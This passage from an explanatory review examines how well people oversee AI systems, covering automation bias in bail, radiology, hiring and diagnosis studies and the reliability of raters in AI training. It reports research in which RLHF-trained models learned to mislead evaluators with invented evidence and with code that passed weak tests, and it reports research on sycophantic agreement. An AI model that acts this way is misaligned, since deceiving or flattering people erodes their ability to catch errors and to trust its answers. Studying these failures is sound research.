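More recent evidence shows that combining people and AI can also beat strong AI systems. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made from more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and machines made different errors, which tended to cancel out. However, pooling several diagnoses is different from asking one person to approve a machine's answer. An officer who sees "212th" before opening the file may not form an independent opinion.

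### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how such scores affect people's predictions. In June 2018 they asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss a court date if released. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants whose later conduct the researchers knew, and earned a bonus for accuracy. A randomly chosen group also saw an algorithm's risk score.

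The algorithm was mediocre, though comparable to those courts used at the time. It would have scored a defendant who broke the terms of release higher than one who did not about 67% of the time. Participants who saw its scores still made less accurate predictions than it did. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. Overseers who are this poor at judging when they or the algorithm are right will struggle to catch errors in individual cases, which is the first legal aim.

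Participants also introduced a bias of their own. The algorithm did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race, as judges can. When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimate, it pulled their predictions upwards 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the algorithm's score when the defendant was black.

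*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment, with 2,140 lay participants, that separated predicting a risk from deciding what to do about it. A judge must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against that person's liberty, and an official who grants home-improvement loans must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. The experiment therefore compared decisions made with and without a risk score by participants who perceived the same risk.

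The scores made predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight people gave to risk. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk and granted 8.3% less aid. This matters for the fourth legal aim, individual consideration, because a person can read the whole file and still give too little weight to what the score leaves out.

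Judges may behave differently from online workers. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases in other studies. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in a simulation. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

Later work suggests that algorithmic advice doesn't have to make decisions less fair. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 lay participants decided whether to grant parole. The researchers balanced the AI's recommendations and, in one condition, showed participants visually how ethnically biased the AI might be. In that condition, participants showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone.

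### Deliberately wrong suggestions in radiology

Experiments with professionals can test automation bias more directly. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

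| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column applies the two measured rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists improved on them, and only slightly. Automation bias only partly explains this, because f was also high: the radiologists gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right.

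The fall in accuracy is large, but it does not measure what happens in hospitals. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the AI was simulated, that its errors were far more common than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient was affected. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists might take more care over a real patient, but research on rare targets suggests that they would find rare errors harder to catch.

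The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so some of the 12 mammograms might have misled the radiologists even without a suggestion. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes avoids this problem because its ten readers, from British breast-screening services, examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' eyes settled less often and for less time on these cases.

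These errors of omission are a particular problem for the first legal aim, because the readers could find many of these cancers without the AI. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

Radiologists can still perform better overall with AI support. In MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. Both methods correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. An AI's errors can badly mislead radiologists even if its help improves their results overall, provided those errors are rare enough. The trial supports AI-assisted screening, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it does not show how well radiologists catch the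 AI's mistakes.

### Physicians and language models

A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it again, but checking a written diagnosis may require almost as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this could be why language models have helped physicians less than image-reading systems have.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with randomly assigned access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now outdated, but it scored well above the physicians on these cases and still helped them very little. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did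 not test either explanation.

Later trials examined what happens when the model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult the model. One group received the model's ordinary advice. The other received advice that the researchers had altered to include clinically significant errors on three of the cases, and its physicians reasoned less accurately.

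These physicians had relevant expertise, had recently studied AI, and were free to ignore the model, yet its errors still affected their work. A deployer therefore can't assume that an overseer who has completed the training required by Article 26(2) will catch errors. But the trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison. The physicians might have done worse without the course.

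A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with a newer model. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The group that also saw the model's general accuracy and a warning signal for each case scored significantly higher. Physicians who saw only the recommendations had therefore missed errors that comparable colleagues could catch. Attention may not fully explain the difference, since the warning signals came from three other language models and gave physicians extra information.

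### Whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations

Discrimination is one of the errors that overseers need to catch. Kaya and Bogers (2026) observe that few experiments have yet compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions. One of the most relevant to the AI Act comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

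Each professional made 12 decisions, each time choosing which of two applicants to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the relevant task.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first worked without AI. The second received grades and explanations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

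The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, their choices had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI reversed it and also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) also wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, EU Policy Lab (2025) put more emphasis on the finding that overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

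These accounts are compatible, because a weak influence on each decision can change the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose an employer makes 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and the AI's advice lowers the chance of choosing the woman from 50% to 45%. About 50 fewer women would get a job, even though someone reviewing any one decision would see an officer thinking independently.

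The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the discrimination, since most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. In later interviews, 13 of the participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company first when its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

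This is discouraging for the third legal aim, having an answerable person, as well as for the first. An organisation can name an overseer who knows that the system may discriminate, but that person may think fairness is the employer's responsibility. The experiment also suggests that warnings may not be enough, since the warning did not prevent the AI from influencing choices against women. The warning may have helped a little, but the experiment cannot show whether it did because no group used the generic AI without one.

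The experiment provides less evidence about individual consideration. Participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant, such as age, education and an interview score, and could not read a CV or ask questions. When interviewed, participants said they were better than an AI at judging particular circumstances and personal qualities, but the experiment gave them no opportunity to show this.

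### How far automation bias affects experts

Researchers disagree about how seriously automation bias affects domain experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine of those studies found evidence of automation bias and four did not.

The survey attributes much of this difference to the participants and their tasks. Five of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and earned more by working quickly. Two others recruited people with expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts do their own kind of task, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also involved experts doing familiar work. (The survey's breakdown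 of the studies that found bias adds up to ten rather than nine, so the tally is approximate.)

This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to judges or personnel officers. It may also explain why some laboratory results look so bad, because people who don't care about a task have little reason to check the machine's answer. But counting studies gives a small, inconclusive experiment the same weight as a large one. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than assessing present facts, so the survey cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of task difficulty.

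The strongest evidence that experience protects people from being misled by AI comes from a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 when they saw its false alarms. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group was so small that one or two unusually resistant experts could account for the result among very experienced readers.

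In the mammography experiments, however, very experienced radiologists doing their own kind of task rated fewer than half of the cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites similar results for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

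Experts may also be susceptible to bad advice from any source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If the source matters little, the remedy may have less to do with attitudes to machines than with how easily professionals can check someone else's conclusions.

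Together, the studies suggest that experience reduces automation bias but does not reliably eliminate it. The hospital group could sensibly require the officer who oversees the ranking tool to have recruitment experience, but that experience wouldn't justify assuming that the officer will notice when a well-qualified applicant is ranked 212th.

### Distrust after visible errors

Algorithm aversion arises partly because, as Green and Chen note, people tolerate errors less from an algorithm than from other people. Visible early errors are especially damaging. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical, so that they relied on it too little in later decisions. Suppose the ranking tool puts an obviously excellent bookkeeper near the bottom on the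 officer's first morning. The officer will probably catch that error, but may then overturn sound rankings for weeks. Those wrongful overrides could outnumber the errors that the officer's suspicion helps to catch.

The order of the errors therefore matters. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which encouraged trust. If it had begun with several obvious mistakes, the radiologists might have rejected more of the later suggestions, both wrong and correct.

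Some people are reluctant to follow an AI even when they have had little chance to see it fail. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they received no feedback on how well they or the AI had done. They seem to have distrusted the AI's ability to assess applicants, or preferred their own criteria.

### Routine work, rare errors and liability

Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of a wrong suggestion or a particular screen with some confidence, but only under the conditions of the experiment. Participants usually review a few dozen cases in one or two sessions, while an overseer may use the same tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour might change with repeated use.

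They divide the total effect of a tool at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect of using the tool for the first time, and the habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes. Suppose the ranking tool raises the officer's accuracy by six percentage points on the first day, but after three months, growing dependence on it has reduced that gain by four points. The total effect is then two points, but a one-afternoon experiment would measure close to six. Habituation could also improve accuracy if the officer gradually learns which rankings to distrust.

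When a trial switches the tool on and off at random for individual cases, using it on some cases may change how the officer approaches the others. If so, the unassisted cases no longer show how the officer would have worked without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout the trial, giving others no access to it, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times.

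Their design would also measure what happens when people lose access to a tool they are used to. This matters for the power to intervene, because an overseer who stops a system may have to do its work by hand. Sánchez reports an early warning from four Polish endoscopy centres, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

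Experiments also make errors unrealistically common. In the mammography study, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and in both trials of AI-trained physicians, half the cases came with faulty advice. Researchers do this because if a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a participant who reviews 40 of them will most likely see no errors. But a high error rate may make participants suspicious, so the experiments could underestimate how often reviewers miss errors in routine work.

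Liability is difficult to reproduce too. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, approximated one part of it. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on several occasions, with some deliberately incorrect AI results, and the researchers said only some of the time that the AI results would stay on record. A record that someone might later inspect creates realistic pressure, but much less than a lawsuit would. Sánchez notes that a doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one, so real liability could also push doctors either toward or away from the AI's recommendation.

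These experiments barely test the second legal aim, being able to intervene when a system goes wrong. Participants decided one case at a time and were not asked whether the whole system should be stopped. Judging a whole system is a separate skill, as the example of a sepsis-warning model used in hundreds of American hospitals shows. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The clinicians who used it had seen one patient's alert at a time, so they had little chance of recognising how badly it performed overall.

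## Experiments on people who rate and label for training

People who label training data have the same reason as overseers to trust a machine too much, because they often check what an AI has already suggested. In this method, which researchers call pre-annotation, an AI system labels thousands of documents and people correct its mistakes, which is faster than labelling from scratch.

Experiments on labellers and raters can therefore measure false acceptance rates in the same way as experiments on overseers. Researchers can also train a model on people's approval and then test whether its errors have become harder to spot. The main experiment of this kind found that they had, but other researchers have since challenged it.

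### Checking an AI's suggested labels

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowd workers to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers had written the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work, and experts had already established the correct values.

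Three features of the task varied at random and independently of each other, which produced eight groups (a 2×2×2 design):

- Participants who marked a suggestion as incorrect either had to enter the right value or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants either could or could not win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

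Participants who had to enter the right value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that accounted for personal characteristics found no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for reporting errors without much changing their ability to recognise them. A developer who mainly wants to keep wrong labels out of the data would still have reason to worry.

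Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to document every time they rejected an AI's recommendation. If the hospital group requires its personnel officer to justify each override in writing, it will have better records, but the officer may override fewer rankings and leave some wrong ones in place.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than sceptics, who rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If only 5% had been wrong, the sceptics' mistaken rejections might have outnumbered the additional errors they caught, so the result doesn't show that sceptics make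 better labellers in general.

The bonus made no consistent difference, perhaps because it was small and 90% of participants could not win it. Early errors did not make people more suspicious either, unlike in the experiments on algorithm aversion. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's opinion, and people can lose trust over an error only if they notice it.

Participants missed many of the errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They caught 82% of typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. They also spent about the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a particular accounting method, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

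The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these errors people would have made anyway. The effect of the extra work is the clearest sign that people took a shortcut, because having to type in a number should not change whether anyone thinks the AI is right.

Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labels based on an AI's suggestions contained more systematic errors, while labels made from scratch contained more random ones. Systematic errors are more serious because training can amplify them and the usual quality check, which measures agreement between labelers, may not reveal them when several people accept the same wrong suggestion.

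### Judging a model that is usually right

Raters often have to judge answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what a rater working on a good model would already believe.

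In Study 1, each of 192 online participants answered four questions with two options each. The questions concerned contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave their own answer, then chatted with a language model and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each participant saw.

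Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. They overturned 72 of its 192 wrong answers (37.5%) but, judging by their overall score, also rejected about 18% of its right ones. They therefore corrected the model in about 9% of all cases and wrongly overruled it in about 13%, which accounts for the loss of four percentage points. The 37.5% may overstate their ability to catch errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 cases, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information by questioning it.

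Before the chat, half of the participants read an argument for each of the two answers, both written by a language model. This is a simple form of the AI debates that researchers have proposed as an aid to judges. Participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer than the others did. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison for those cases. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for participants who saw no arguments, but the planned tests showed no significant advantage. They also gave less accurate probabilities, partly because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

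Participants in Study 2 had much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them $17.50 a question, and had each answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of them also received a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4.

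The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4's answers alone were right 75% of the time, so participants each did about 16 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Experts who examined the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so a better list might have helped.

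After searching online, participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confidence rose even among the second wave of recruits, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret the increase as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a participant might verify three true statements in an argument and conclude that the answer was right, although the argument failed at a fourth. The research still had some value, because confidence rose less when the answer was wrong.

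Ten other people researched the questions online without seeing an AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that seeing the model's answer holds good researchers back, and its members were not randomly assigned. But the results are a reason to test whether it does, since raters always see the output they are judging.

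In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. They suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, but its advantage shrinks as models improve.

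### Whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot

A wrong answer can survive training because raters missed the error or because training made the answer more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models of about seven billion parameters with RLHF and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

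In the question-answering task, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two AI models. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them with a program that rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

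Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, evaluated answers in the question-answering task, and ten engineering and computer science students evaluated programs in the programming task. The question-answering evaluators could read the passage, the programming evaluators could run the program with their own tests, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

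| Task and source of reward | Time limit | False acceptance rate before RLHF | False acceptance rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

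Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators became less accurate, depending on the setting, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also did not try less hard, since the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

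Detection rates could fall merely because training removes the obvious errors. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by calculating false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question-answering item had only two options, so both versions of the model argued for the same wrong answer. The rise in approval must therefore come largely from more persuasive arguments for that answer. The trained model produced fewer arguments that contradicted themselves and invented more plausible evidence, such as economic statistics that a passage did not contain. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and their more tangled code made the mistakes harder to find.

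At these rates, a provider would have to reduce errors by about 37% to keep undetected errors from rising in the first setting, because 41.0 is about 63% of 65.1. The models did not achieve this reduction.

#### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that when they ran the published code, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to two problems in the question-answering task.

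During RLHF, the software had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model being trained, but no part of the passage. Training could still reward an argument for sounding good, even though the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it.

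Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer language model that could read the full passages, gave both models those passages, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (an appendix gives 36% to 70%), whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

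This is a serious challenge, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and it was not the one in which false acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their result shows that RLHF can make answers much more accurate when the models have the information they need. They did no human study, though, so it is unclear from their work whether people would find the remaining errors easier or harder to spot.

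In their own check, they went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original pattern, which seems to have depended on several details of the set-up.

Wen and colleagues responded that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check an answer against a long document. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid them. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these restrictions, and that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other ways of checking the arguments.

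The response is more convincing about the reward model than about the passages. Raters do approve summaries of documents they haven't read in full, but a developer who wants correct answers has every reason to give the model the document. Without it, the model can learn little except how to sound right.

The human results are still valid measurements of those particular models, and they show that training can make the same wrong answer more persuasive. It is uncertain how often this happens when developers give models and raters adequate information. Suppose errors fall from 51% to 28%, as in the corrected run, and evaluators initially accept 46.7% of them. Undetected errors would become more common only if evaluators later accepted more than about 85% of the remaining errors. That is possible but would require a much larger effect than Wen and colleagues measured.

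The critique applies less to the programming result. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues did not test this. The larger limitation may be that the reward relied on two simple tests, which are a poor check on a program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often. Developers who train models on thorough automatic tests come closer to rewarding actual correctness.

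### Raters' preference for agreeable answers

A rater can also reward a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then worked out which features best predicted the workers' choices.

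Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, so sycophancy was one moderate influence among several.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why, and one that convincingly agreed with it. The workers did not hold the belief and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

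The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than a full correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary sycophantic answers would probably be less persuasive.

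These preferences did not always make the trained model more sycophantic. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Selecting answers with the reward model reduced two of the three forms the researchers measured. This fits the theoretical result that the same raters' choices can make a model more or less sycophantic.

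Agreement is sometimes appropriate. If the personnel officer correctly says that an applicant lacks a required certificate, the model should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. An AI grader assessed whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. Its assessments matched those of most human reviewers in about 92% of 299 test cases.

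| Data | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

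Across all claims, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. These results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery.

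Still, a weak preference can matter after training. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the 60% in the earlier CV summary example, which strong training turned into 98%. The comparison is rough because many of these agreeable answers were right, and raters may have preferred some of them for other reasons.

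The bigger lesson for developers may be that ratings depend heavily on who gives them. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured agreeable answers, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured them. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture that people are worse at rating replies to beliefs they hold. But the three sets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish hired raters from users, and accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour. Users' ratings also played a part in the excessively flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

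Replacing raters with an AI judge would not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasised those values. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so three points is not an estimate for ordinary rubrics. Giving a finished model a profile of the user, which involves no raters, had a larger effect of about seven points across 14 models.

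### When expert raters disagree

Crowd workers lack specialist knowledge, so an obvious improvement is to hire experts. Jafari and colleagues measured how much experts agree in a field where bad answers can lead to deaths. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated an AI's limits. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

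The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings show no consistent relation. Researchers commonly regard values below 0.40 as poor, and the coefficients here ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error.

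Raters disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, which are among the most dangerous cases. Scores for these answers had average deviations of about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had understood the instructions but held different views of good care. The first began by looking for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly content if an answer avoided it. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances, and expected the AI to say explicitly that it was not a professional. On the factor about the AI's limits, the third gave a score of 2 to 92% of the answers, including 96% of those the first had given a 4.

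The usual response to disagreement is to average the scores. That works if raters share a standard and make random mistakes in applying it, but here averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3 that neither psychiatrist would defend. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle which view of care a model should learn.

This result doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. Raters in RLHF usually compare two answers, and a comparison removes differences in strictness. If one psychiatrist scores everything two points lower than another, both will still prefer the same answer. But strictness explains only part of the disagreement. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 on a factor sees little difference between them, while a colleague sees clear differences. Three raters are also too few to show how psychiatrists in general would disagree.

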